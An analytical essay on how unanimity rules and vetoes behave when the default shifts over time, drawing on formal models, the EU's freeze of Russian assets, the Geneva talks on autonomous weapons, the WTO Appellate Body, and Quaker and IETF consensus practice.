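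The political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls this the "joint-decision trap" and, in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), explains it by what happens when the parties fail to agree. When governments first consider a joint programme, any of them can refuse and keep its own policy, so if they all join, they probably all expect to gain. Once the programme is running and nobody can leave, refusing a change keeps the old joint policy in force. A single member who prefers that policy can then preserve it after it has stopped serving its original purpose. If the joint system also forbids members to act alone, they may be unable to solve a problem either together or separately.

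Scharpf goes slightly too far in concluding that the link between unanimity and Pareto optimality holds only for one-off decisions. If redirecting the aid would leave one state worse off and nobody compensates it, the change is not a Pareto improvement, and the outdated policy may still be Pareto-optimal. His stronger point is that a policy can be Pareto-optimal and still fail by the standards that everyone accepted when they adopted it.

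The trap does not depend entirely on formal vetoes, either. German ministries came to seek near-unanimity even where the law allowed a majority to decide, partly to present a united front to finance ministers. Scharpf thinks members of a joint system can escape the trap if they work to solve common problems instead of bargaining over their separate interests, but he found that bargaining had prevailed in Germany and in the European Community.

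### Who gains from waiting

In the example of A, B and C, A needed a payment of at least 1 to accept Y = (5, 7, 6) in place of S = (6, 3, 1). Suppose the three parties face no expiry date, but S changes if they do nothing. The table shows how this affects the minimum payment A needs, and what each party would get if they divided the gain from Y equally.

| Where inaction leads | Least that A must receive on top of Y | Total gain from Y | Result of an equal split of the gain |
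|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 1) | 1 | 8 | (8.7, 5.7, 3.7) |
| (9, 1, 0) | 4 | 8 | (11.7, 3.7, 2.7) |
| (3, 3, 1) | 0 | 11 | (6.7, 6.7, 4.7) |

If inaction leads to (9, 1, 0), a deal is still possible, because B and C together gain 12 from Y and can pay A 4 to accept it. But A now gets more from the same proposal, and B's veto did not stop B's share from falling from 3 to 1. If inaction leads to (3, 3, 1) instead, A gains 2 from Y and accepts it without payment.

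A veto therefore favours whoever gains from delay, who may not be the person who started with the most. In the second row, A has a reason to prolong the talks. In the third, A has a reason to hurry, and B or C could hold out for a payment from A.

A can demand more for its consent even before anything has changed. Suppose the parties vote today on adopting Y for ten years, and everyone knows that if they reject it, S will last one more year and (9, 1, 0) will follow for nine. A can expect an average of 8.7 a year by refusing, so B and C must offer at least 3.7 a year for its consent. The default for a ten-year decision is everything that would happen over the ten years if the parties did not agree, and looking only at today's holdings can be badly misleading.

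### Decay that hurts everyone

When inflation erodes a fixed minimum wage, employers gain what low-paid workers lose, so employers have no reason to update it. Other changes hurt everyone. When cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, so many people died under the existing traffic rules that all sides agreed something had to change. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, use the word "decay" only for this second kind of change. They prove that decay can break the gridlock that vetoes would otherwise cause, though one side may get all the benefit.

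Their model has two parties, a Proposer who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and a Voter who can refuse them. A policy has a position on a line and a quality, and both parties want higher quality. Suppose the Voter's ideal position is 0 and the Proposer's is 3. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the policy's position and the party's ideal, plus the quality the policy has lost. The policy starts at 0 with perfect quality and loses 1 unit of quality a year unless the parties renew it.

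Without decay, the Voter would veto every change. But after one year of decay, the Voter would lose 1 by keeping the old policy. The Proposer can therefore offer to restore the quality if the policy moves to position 1, where the Voter also loses 1² = 1. The Voter is then indifferent, and in the model it accepts. By year 4 the same process has moved the policy to 2, and by year 9 to 3, where it stays. In general, the position after *t* years is √(*λt*/*α*) until it reaches the Proposer's ideal, where *λ* is the yearly loss of quality and *α* is the weight the Voter gives to position.

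| Year | Position | Voter's loss with the deals | Voter's loss if it vetoed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 | 16 |

For the first nine years, the Voter does no better than if it had let the policy decay. If the parties can make a new deal at any moment, the policy's quality never visibly falls, so an outsider sees only a veto holder repeatedly giving way for no obvious reason. Looking ahead does not help the Voter in this example. It could threaten to refuse until the Proposer offered better terms, but the Proposer knows the Voter would eventually prefer position 3 to a ruined policy.

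Both parties would do better with a long-term agreement. If they fixed the policy at 2 for the first nine years and kept its quality perfect, the Voter's average yearly loss would fall from 4.5 under the series of deals to 4, and the Proposer's from 1.5 to 1. But the Voter would have to make the concession at once and trust the Proposer not to use the next round of decay to ask for more. Callander and Martin argue that legislatures generally cannot make such promises, because a later session can undo them.

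This result partly rebuts the criticism of unanimity, since vetoes do not protect a status quo that is getting worse for everyone. But a veto may also fail to protect the player who holds it. When the status quo is decaying, the right to make proposals can matter more than a veto. The Voter ends up with a worse position because only the Proposer can make offers. If the Voter could make them, it would propose restoring the quality and leaving the position at 0, and the Proposer would accept.

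Repairs are slower in practice. If making a proposal is costly, the Proposer lets decay build up between offers. If the Voter notices decay before the Proposer does, the Proposer cannot tell how much to ask for, and the Voter rejects some offers. Callander and Martin find that slow decay is then more likely to build up than a sudden crisis, which usually gets a quick response. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* argues that a minority party may also block repairs, even when the failure hurts the public, because poor results make voters think less of the party in power, so what looks like decay works more like drift.

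### Today's decision as tomorrow's default

Parties can also oppose policies they would otherwise both support, because each decision becomes the default for the next one. Suppose a conservative legislator thinks emergency spending would bring the country 3 units of benefit in this year's recession. He also expects the other party to veto any cut afterwards, and thinks the spending would do 1 unit of harm in each of the next four ordinary years. He votes no because the total harm of 4 exceeds the benefit of 3, although both parties want the spending now. Similarly, the other party may refuse to cut spending in a boom because it expects conservatives to veto any later increase.

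In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) study two parties who repeatedly choose between a left-wing and a right-wing policy. Events change what each party wants, but one is always further to the right than the other. A policy remains in force until both agree to replace it, and neither can pay the other. They prove that each party will sometimes vote for the policy on its own side even when it currently prefers the other one, because the policy they choose now will be the default the next time they disagree.

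The effect reinforces itself because a party that expects more disagreement also expects defaults to last longer, so it defends its preferred default more stubbornly and causes more disagreement. In one of their examples, both parties prefer the right-wing policy on average, though one only barely does. They prefer different policies 34 per cent of the time but vote for different policies 77 per cent of the time. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that negotiations can stop completely even between parties with arbitrarily similar preferences, if they are patient enough.

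This objection to unanimity is serious and goes beyond Buchanan and Tullock's decision costs, because here the parties fail to agree even though voting costs nothing. Requiring more people's consent makes the problem worse. More extreme members must then agree, and each member whose consent is needed has a stronger reason to defend the default. Under simple majority rule, the distortion disappears because the voter in the middle can always reverse a decision later. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, find that someone who controls today's proposal will hold back if those who later propose and veto changes are likely to agree with each other about reform.

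The objection is weaker if parties can compensate each other, and it can also be addressed without removing the vetoes. If each policy expires on a fixed date and the default is set in advance, today's vote no longer affects anyone's bargaining position in the next one. Britain's income tax, for example, lapses unless parliament renews it every year. Dziuda and Loeper prove that a well-chosen default for each set of circumstances gives the parties at least as high a total payoff as letting the last decision stand. But someone has to choose those defaults, and Dziuda and Loeper suspect that the parties would fight over them for the same reasons.

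### Six doublings

A veto holder can gain more from delay when the default is changing faster, and AI is developing quickly. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of about four months for a stricter measure requiring an 80 per cent success rate.

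At one doubling every four months, a two-year negotiation spans six doublings, a factor of 64. If the best systems could do one day's work when the talks began, they could do 64 working days' work, about three months, by the end. The factor would be about 11 at one doubling every seven months and nearly 300 at one every 89 days.

These figures are rough. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Nobody knows whether the trend will last another two years. The ability to complete longer test tasks also does not translate directly into income or power, so the figures cannot show how far S would move in that time, or in whose favour. But if negotiators spent two years drafting rules for the systems they knew at the start, those rules could easily no longer fit the systems in use by the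 end.

### Why inaction may still be special

Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out. Many philosophers defend this distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and it gives some support to vetoes. If B and C adopt Y over A's objection, they take 1 unit from A. If the group does nothing and C's share falls from 1 to 0, perhaps nobody has taken anything from C.

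But a veto is also an act. Someone who vetoes a flood wall that his neighbours want to build has more in common with a man who holds back a rescuer than with one who walks past. Drift often results from people's actions too. The American employers who left the common insurance pools acted deliberately, even though Congress did nothing. The distinction between doing and allowing also protects what a person has better than what he hopes to get. If the parties vote before S drifts to (9, 1, 0), A has a good claim to the 6 it already holds and a weaker one to the 3 it would gain by waiting. A unanimity rule lets A demand compensation for both.

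Irreversibility is a stronger reason for caution. A group that rejects a proposal today can usually adopt it next year, but it may be unable to undo the proposal once adopted. Suppose an irreversible change has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, so acting now is worth 2 on average. If the group loses 1 by waiting a year but learns the change's true value, it can adopt the change only if it is worth 10. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average.

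This reasoning assumes that the group can still choose next year. If there is a chance *p* that the opportunity will disappear before then and leave everyone with nothing, waiting is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 1, which is less than 2 when *p* is above one half. The group should also act now if waiting costs more than 4. Delay is valuable when it brings information and keeps options open, but it may do neither when the default is changing.

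It is also easy to claim that delay would be ruinous. In Callander and Martin's model, the Proposer gets its way because the existing policy is about to get worse, so a real proposer has an incentive to exaggerate the danger. People who gain from drift benefit from insisting that nothing is wrong. Suspending vetoes whenever someone declared an emergency would give a great deal of power to whoever could declare one.

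One can test such a claim by asking the proposer to separate the repair from everything else. If the policy is decaying, he could restore its quality without moving it towards his own ideal, or accept a measure that expires after a year. A refusal suggests that he wants more than the repair. The test is less useful when a temporary measure would have permanent effects, or when every repair favours somebody. For example, American cities could not update their traffic rules without deciding how much of the street belonged to drivers and how much to pedestrians.

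## What has happened in consensus bodies when the default moved?

When an arrangement expires unless every member agrees to renew it, any one member can end it. The European Union froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank as a sanction after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Because EU sanctions require unanimity, all 27 governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months from 2022 to 2025. If one government had refused, Russia would have gotten its money back by default.

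No member state refused to renew the freeze, although Hungary in particular threatened to, according to *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the lawyers Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp. But even a small risk of refusal adds up over repeated votes. If each renewal had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the freeze would have had about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals, or five years.

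On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU, in which national ministers vote, removed the need to renew its freeze on Russian assets. As Kreilinger explains in *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), it used a treaty article on economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia were outvoted. The freeze now lasts until Russia has ended the war and paid reparations, and Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk to Europe's economy. The money can be released only if the European Commission proposes it and a qualified majority agrees, which normally means 15 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population.

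The vote left the money frozen but changed the default from release to continued freezing. Before the vote, any one government could have ended the freeze. Now four governments can keep it in place if their countries have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population.

This was urgent because EU leaders wanted to use the frozen money to support a large loan to Ukraine, which one veto could have undermined. They had also learned of an American and Russian peace plan that would have put the assets to commercial use for both countries. Liboreiro reports in *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets* that €185 billion of the money sits in Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Belgium therefore worried about being held liable, and its prime minister, Bart De Wever, doubted that there was an economic emergency.

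### Was the majority vote lawful?

Leichsenring and Popp think it was not. The EU treaties forbid governments to use powers from other policy areas for measures that belong to foreign policy, and the EU's Court of Justice classifies a measure by its main purpose. The new freeze repeats the old sanction almost word for word. The Commission also presented it as part of a plan to finance Ukraine. Leichsenring and Popp find it hard to see why the same freeze should be foreign policy in one regulation and economic policy in the next.

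The Council answered that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage in Europe, further damaging the European economy. In a comment on Verfassungsblog, Bruno Immanuel Striebel adds that the Court has not yet interpreted the relevant article in its present form, and has allowed foreign policy aims under other powers before. Leichsenring accepts both points but replies that the main purpose still decides. He also notes that earlier emergency measures over the war in Ukraine had an end date, while this one has only a review.

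The critics have the stronger argument about purpose, since the economic reasoning would cover almost any sanction against a country at war. Yet they sympathise with the aim and think the governments had no realistic alternative. They worry that Hungary or another outvoted state could win in court and so remove the security for the loan.

An anonymous diplomat quoted by Liboreiro defended the vote as carrying out an earlier decision by EU leaders that the assets should stay frozen until Russia paid for the damage. But agreeing to that goal did not mean giving up the right to vote on the freeze every six months. Hungary had consented to a series of short freezes, and it got an indefinite one that it could not refuse.

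Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta did not vote against the regulation, but Kreilinger reports that they attached a statement asking that it not become a precedent. He also warns that the outvoted states may retaliate by vetoing decisions that still require unanimity. The security of a veto depends on the procedure for deciding which measures it applies to, and in this case a qualified majority decided, subject to the Court.

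### Leaving unanimity by unanimity

In September 2026, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's head of foreign policy, to ask for more majority voting on foreign policy. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes their warning that without common action "we will have legitimacy but no strength". They also wanted governments to stop tying foreign policy votes to unrelated disputes.

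Article 31 of the EU treaty already lets the leaders of the member states move further foreign policy decisions to qualified majority voting, except those with military or defence implications. But they must agree to this unanimously, so any one of the 16 governments that did not sign the letter could block the change, even if the other 26 supported it.

Buchanan and Tullock's case for choosing rules unanimously assumed that people cannot foresee how a rule will affect them, but EU governments know rather well how the unanimity rule affects them. A government that often disagrees with the rest would lose its main source of influence if it gave up its veto. Viktor Orbán, whose government had blocked or delayed many decisions, lost power in Hungary in April 2026, but unanimity is still required, and the next government that relies on its veto can use it to block a change to the rule.

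### Talks that were about to expire

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also faced a deadline in 2026. The convention restricts weapons such as blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes only if none of them openly objects.

In 2016 the parties set up a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In 2023 they gave the group a new mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that this mandate expired in 2026. Unless the parties agreed on a new one at their review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November, the experts would have no instructions to continue.

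Most governments wanted a treaty. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report that also compares the proposals for the new mandate.

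| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

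The American government argued that countries could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also thought that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

### Who objected to what?

The final document records that the parties failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure, but it does not name the countries that objected. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a legal group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate".

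In his account, the draft grew weaker over the last night. On Friday afternoon it called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Later drafts replaced this with an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then with one that had binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

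Other accounts support the main point. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes Russia as leading the opposition and cites diplomats who thought it was acting in bad faith. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", but it does not report that he named any.

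The American role is harder to establish. The United States opposed a binding treaty, and Løvold's title makes it jointly responsible for the failure. But in his account of the final hours, Russia refuses each draft, and the diplomats in Antena 3's report contrast Russia with American delegates seeking a text everyone could accept. Once Russia had objected, no other government had to reveal whether it would have done the same. The United States may have been ready to accept "negotiate", or it may have been glad to let Russia take the blame. The same uncertainty applies to other countries that develop such weapons. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also counts European and NATO states among those willing to consider a protocol.

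The treaty's supporters made almost all the concessions because they had more to lose without a mandate. Russia could accept that outcome, since it would stay free to develop these weapons. The supporters would have lost the only talks that included all the major military powers. They too could have vetoed the weak text, but that would have led to the default of no mandate, which Russia was content with.

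### An achievement or a delay?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a "significant achievement". She told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, according to A News. Thöni was also pleased, and the Swiss foreign ministry described a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Their praise is reasonable, because the experts previously had to collect elements and now have to write the instrument itself and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

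The International Committee of the Red Cross thought the conference had missed an opportunity. Campaigners were harsher. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused the parties of "pushing the can down the road for two more years", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The subtitle of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere.

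The expert group's record partly supports the critics. In September it agreed that commanders should limit the targets, duration and area of an attack and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the Red Cross complained the group had mostly restated existing law. The final text also left out a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although the ban had broad support. The 2028 recommendation will also need consensus, so Russia can refuse again. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, remarked that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", and activists say armies in some conflicts are already using drones that can strike without an operator.

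A protocol would have bound Russia or the United States only if they had joined it. For example, 111 of the 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026, and the other 17 were not bound by it. So the usual defence of a veto, that it protects people from being bound against their will, hardly applies here. Russia's objection stopped other countries from using this forum to write rules for themselves.

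An objector might still have reasons to fear such rules, because a widely accepted ban can make a weapon disreputable, drive away its makers' customers and change how courts and allies judge its use. That harm is real, though much weaker than being forced to disarm. 日本時事新聞 makes the opposite argument from Japan's point of view, that a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would leave Japan bound and its neighbours free. That is a good reason for Japan to prefer rules that include everyone, and perhaps to stay out of a protocol that doesn't, but not to prevent others from agreeing on one. Governments have gone around the convention before, when its parties could not agree on cluster bombs and a group of states concluded a separate treaty in 2008.

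### A court that ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members, which appoint the judges of its appeals court for trade disputes, the Appellate Body, by consensus. The court has had no judges since 2020. It is supposed to have seven, who serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each case.

The United States had complained for years, under presidents of both parties, that the WTO's appeal judges exceeded their authority, treated their earlier rulings as binding precedents and missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. From 2017 it refused to let WTO members begin choosing replacements. As the judges' terms ran out, their number fell to three by October 2018 and to one after 10 December 2019. The last judge could not hear a case alone, and her term ended on 30 November 2020.

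Abolishing the WTO's Appellate Body would have required every member's agreement. The United States could instead block new appointments while the judges' terms expired. Some 130 members have backed a proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States has blocked it month after month. The court was working in 2016, but members who wanted to keep it that way could not protect it with a veto, because the seats would empty by default unless everyone agreed to fill them.

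### Adopted unless everyone objects

The WTO's founders had already dealt with a similar problem by reversing a default. Under GATT, the earlier trade agreement, a panel of experts ruled on each dispute, but the ruling took effect only if all members accepted it, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995, a panel's report has been adopted automatically unless all members agree to reject it, and the winning country has no reason to agree.

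The WTO kept GATT's consensus rule for dispute rulings but changed what happens when members fail to agree. A GATT ruling lapsed without a consensus to adopt it, which protected the losing party. A WTO ruling now stands unless there is a consensus to reject it, so the same rule protects the winner.

But the WTO's rules also bar members from adopting a report while an appeal is pending. After 2019 a country that lost could appeal to a court without enough judges, and the appeal would stay pending indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the EU in a dispute over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The veto over appointments thus gave losing countries back much of the veto they had lost in 1995, although nobody had changed the rule on adopting reports.

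As a partial workaround, the EU, China and other members agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Like a weapons treaty negotiated outside the Geneva convention, the arrangement binds only those who join, and the United States has not joined.

The WTO also has a rule that expires unless its members renew it. In 1998 they promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, and they have extended the promise repeatedly. India, Indonesia and South Africa have objected that it costs poorer countries revenue. At their 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi, members agreed that the promise would lapse at the next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Another extension would need every member's consent, so any one government could let the promise lapse by withholding its own.

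If the promise had been permanent, the same objectors would have needed everyone's consent to end it. Similarly, if the Appellate Body's judges had stayed in office until the members agreed on successors, the American veto would have kept them there, which is roughly what the EU did with Russia's money. But that rule would also favour some members, because a government that liked the judges' past rulings could refuse every successor.

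## Can a group seek agreement without giving every member a veto?

In Geneva and at the WTO, one government could stop the others because nobody had the authority to judge its objection. Quakers, some activist groups and the engineers who write internet standards also try to avoid deciding by majority, but their groups examine an objection and may then go ahead. This weakens the objector's veto, but somebody has to decide when the group has heard enough.

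### The sense of the meeting

Quakers have made decisions without voting since the seventeenth century. Their business meetings begin in silence, like their worship. Members then speak to the question while a clerk listens for the "sense of the meeting", the direction in which the group is moving. When the group seems ready, the clerk drafts a minute of the decision and reads it out, and the decision stands if the meeting accepts it. According to Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs*, the meeting, not the clerk, has the final say on whether the minute is right. Quakers believe that people who listen patiently to each other can discern God's will, so they give authority to neither a majority nor an individual.

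*Beyond Majority Rule* (Sheeran 1983) draws on a two-year study of Quakers in the Philadelphia area in the 1970s, including about 150 interviews. It retells how one meeting ran out of space in its burial ground. Some members wanted to enlarge it for families without plots, but others wanted to protect the playground of the school next door. They could not agree, so the clerk recorded no decision. Six months later, tempers had cooled and the members settled on a small enlargement that spared the playground. The old boundary, as the status quo, stayed in place while they disagreed, but only until they found something better.

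A Friend can disagree in several ways. Most often he states his disagreement and adds that he does not wish to stand in the way, and the meeting proceeds. He can also ask the clerk to record his opposition. Five board members did this at Pendle Hill, a Quaker study centre, when the board allowed its administrators to make exceptions to a rule against unmarried couples living together. The decision took effect but looked tentative. If he says he is "unable to unite" with the proposal, the meeting normally postpones it, and respected members visit him to find out what troubles him.

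These customs vary. Quaker Openings' *Sceptical Cat isn't sure you read the sense of the meeting aright* (2019) suggests that formally standing aside may no longer be part of official practice in Britain.

Sheeran found that how long a Quaker meeting will wait depends on the importance of the principle, the urgency of the decision, the number of objectors and how much the others respect them. Members may go ahead despite an objection they consider frivolous. Friends Journal's *On "Standing in the Way"* calls it a misconception that every Friend has a veto, and describes standing in the way as a privilege that the community grants to people whose motives it trusts.

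Under a unanimity rule, a landowner can block nine neighbours to get a larger share simply by saying no. In a Quaker meeting he would have to give a reason that the others respect, which makes it much harder to hold out for a payment. The drawback is that protection depends on reputation, so someone who joined last month, or whom the others find tiresome, may get the least protection despite needing it most.

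Quakers hope that waiting will produce an answer nobody had thought of. In 1948 the board of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief organisation, discussed whether to care for 750,000 refugees in Gaza. One former staff member recalled that everyone who spoke thought the job was too big, but that after ten or fifteen minutes of silence they all agreed to take it on. Sheeran thinks such reversals are uncommon. Some disputes continue after everyone has run out of patience, and several Quakers told him that theirs would be settled only after a member or two had died.

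### What the clerk can do

The clerk arranges the agenda, frames the question, encourages quiet members to speak and stops those who go on too long. He also judges when the members agree, and Sheeran saw how a clerk could abuse this power. If the first few speakers favour a plan that the clerk likes, he can announce the sense of the meeting before the plan's opponents have spoken. Each opponent may then assume that nobody else shares his doubts and keep quiet.

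A clerk can cause trouble without meaning to. At the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting of 1975, a few members objected to a larger budget. It was late, and the clerk declared the budget approved before they had withdrawn their objection. Most of the several hundred people present supported the budget, but some were still arguing about the ruling months later. Sheeran thinks the objectors would have stood aside if given the chance. He also reports that a clerk helped to cause the split of 1827 by calling on Philadelphia businessmen far more often than on country Friends.

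Members can correct the clerk. One clerk recalled announcing that a meeting was not ready to buy a bookkeeping machine. A member stood up and said that it was, and the others agreed. But correcting the clerk takes confidence. One woman told Sheeran that she had thought the sense of the meeting was completely different until the clerk voiced it, and she accepted his version without complaint. Sheeran had also read the meeting differently from the clerk.

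He was nevertheless impressed by how rarely clerks abused their position. The clerks he interviewed worried about manipulation, and many saw their task as a religious duty. He has good evidence of what conscientious clerks believe but weaker evidence of how often members feel manipulated, because he visited only about ten of the region's 99 local meetings and people who disliked the process tended to stay away. He came to regard 10 per cent attendance as quite acceptable in many of the meetings he visited.

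The political scientist Jane Mansbridge examined the problem of silent members in *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), a study of a small Vermont town that governed itself through a town meeting and a city crisis centre whose staff decided by consensus. She concluded that consensus suits people whose interests largely coincide. When interests conflict, people who fear a quarrel or doubt their ability to speak may give way without saying so, and the group records an agreement that hides their loss, whereas a vote at least shows how many people lost. Quakers in Britain warn their clerks that silence does not necessarily mean consent.

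### Eighty-eight years

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery. It went from their local meeting up to the yearly meeting, the highest Quaker body in the region. *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery* records that the yearly meeting declined to give "a Positive Judgment" because the question affected so many other places.

Slaveholding therefore remained acceptable among Friends, and owning slaves was safer than publicly criticizing the practice. The Quaker Benjamin Lay once stood barefoot in the snow outside a meeting house to show how poorly clothed enslaved people were. According to Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, Friends expelled him for publishing criticism of slave-owning members.

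The yearly meeting condemned slavery in 1754. In 1758, after a speech by the travelling preacher John Woolman, it urged members to free the people they held. It also sent a committee to visit slaveholders at home and denied leadership positions to members who bought or sold slaves. In 1774 it banned all members from the trade. In 1776, according to American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery*, it told Friends to disown members who still refused to free their slaves.

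So Friends took 66 years to agree that slavery was wrong and another 22 to make members act on it. The case for this patience is that it changed minds. Woolman and his companions persuaded owners one household at a time, and Friends acted before their elected government did. Pennsylvania's assembly did not pass an abolition law until 1780, and that law freed only children born afterwards, who had to serve until they were 28. A majority of Friends might not have voted against slavery in 1688, since many influential members owned slaves.

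But the enslaved people had no part in the search for unity, and they remained enslaved while it went on. Even if they had been full members under a unanimity rule, each owner could still have vetoed abolition, because slavery was the status quo. The meeting could not act until the owners, the only people who stood to lose, agreed or left.

The unity of 1776 also depended on expulsion. Many owners were persuaded, and the meeting removed those who held out. A group that can expel its dissenters can always become unanimous, provided they have somewhere else to go.

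Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758*, which celebrates Woolman's speech, reports that the yearly meeting had no slaveholders left after twenty years. But Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* reports that some owners promised freedom only after further years of service or after their own deaths, and that many sold the people they held. When a member sold a family, the meeting had one fewer slaveholder and was closer to unity, but the family was still enslaved.

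### Principled blocks and fallback votes

Activist groups in the United States took up consensus in the 1970s, partly under Quaker influence. They lacked the Quakers' shared religion, so they needed clearer rules. *On Conflict and Consensus* (1987), by C. T. Butler and Amy Rothstein, sets out a version called formal consensus. A facilitator presents a proposal, and the group lists everyone's concerns and tries to resolve them one by one. A member whose concern remains can stand aside, but can block the proposal only if the group decides that the concern rests on a principle it already accepts or on the welfare of the whole group.

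This moves power from the clerk to the other members. It protects the objector against them only if they are willing to admit that they are breaking their own principles, and not at all if he disagrees with the principles themselves.

Some groups seek consensus first and vote if it fails. In 2011 the general assembly of Occupy Wall Street, the protest camp in New York, could then pass a proposal with nine tenths of those voting. If 200 people voted, 21 opponents would have been needed to block a proposal. Other groups let a decision pass despite one, two or three dissenters.

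The fallback affects the discussion even if it is never used, because it changes what happens if talks fail. Twenty opponents know that the rest can outvote them, so their only bargaining power is the trouble of another meeting. The majority has little reason to look for a solution that includes them if it can vote at once. Requiring several attempts at agreement on different days gives the majority more reason to look for one, and time to find out whether the opponents have a point.

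### Humming

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can take part in its working groups, so it has no list of members who could vote. Participants rely on "rough consensus" instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a working group has to address every technical objection but does not have to accommodate every one.

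Suppose a chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, and several people object. He asks about format B, even more object, and he concludes that the group is stuck. Resnick advises asking instead whether anyone *cannot live with* A, and why. Many people will then admit that they merely prefer B. The group can examine the remaining objections and either change the design or explain why the problems are worth tolerating.

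A chair may decide where to begin by asking supporters of each option to hum. Humming shows roughly how people feel without producing a number that anyone could mistake for a result. If the hums are equally loud, the chair can toss a coin to choose which option the group discusses first. If that option has a fatal flaw, the group has to drop it, however loudly people hummed for it.

Resnick gives two cases that no voting rule would treat as he does. In the first, a hundred participants support a protocol, a few object that it will congest the network, and nobody answers the objection. He finds no consensus here, even if all hundred repeat that the protocol is ready.

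In the other example, about half a dozen experts design a protocol, and one of them wants to replace a standard algorithm with his own more elegant one. The others reply that the existing algorithm works well and a new one brings risks. He then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from his company, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, even though only five people favour it and a hundred oppose it.

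Under these rules, neither force of numbers nor stubbornness should be enough to win. But the chair needs the technical judgement to recognise a good answer and the nerve to tell a hundred people that they have not given one. Resnick admits that this is probably the hardest decision a chair could face and would be extremely difficult for others to review. He also complains that many working groups have drifted towards voting. His document describes principles and does not change the IETF's rules. Ted Hardie (2013) recommended against publishing a draft of it, although he thought the discussion valuable.

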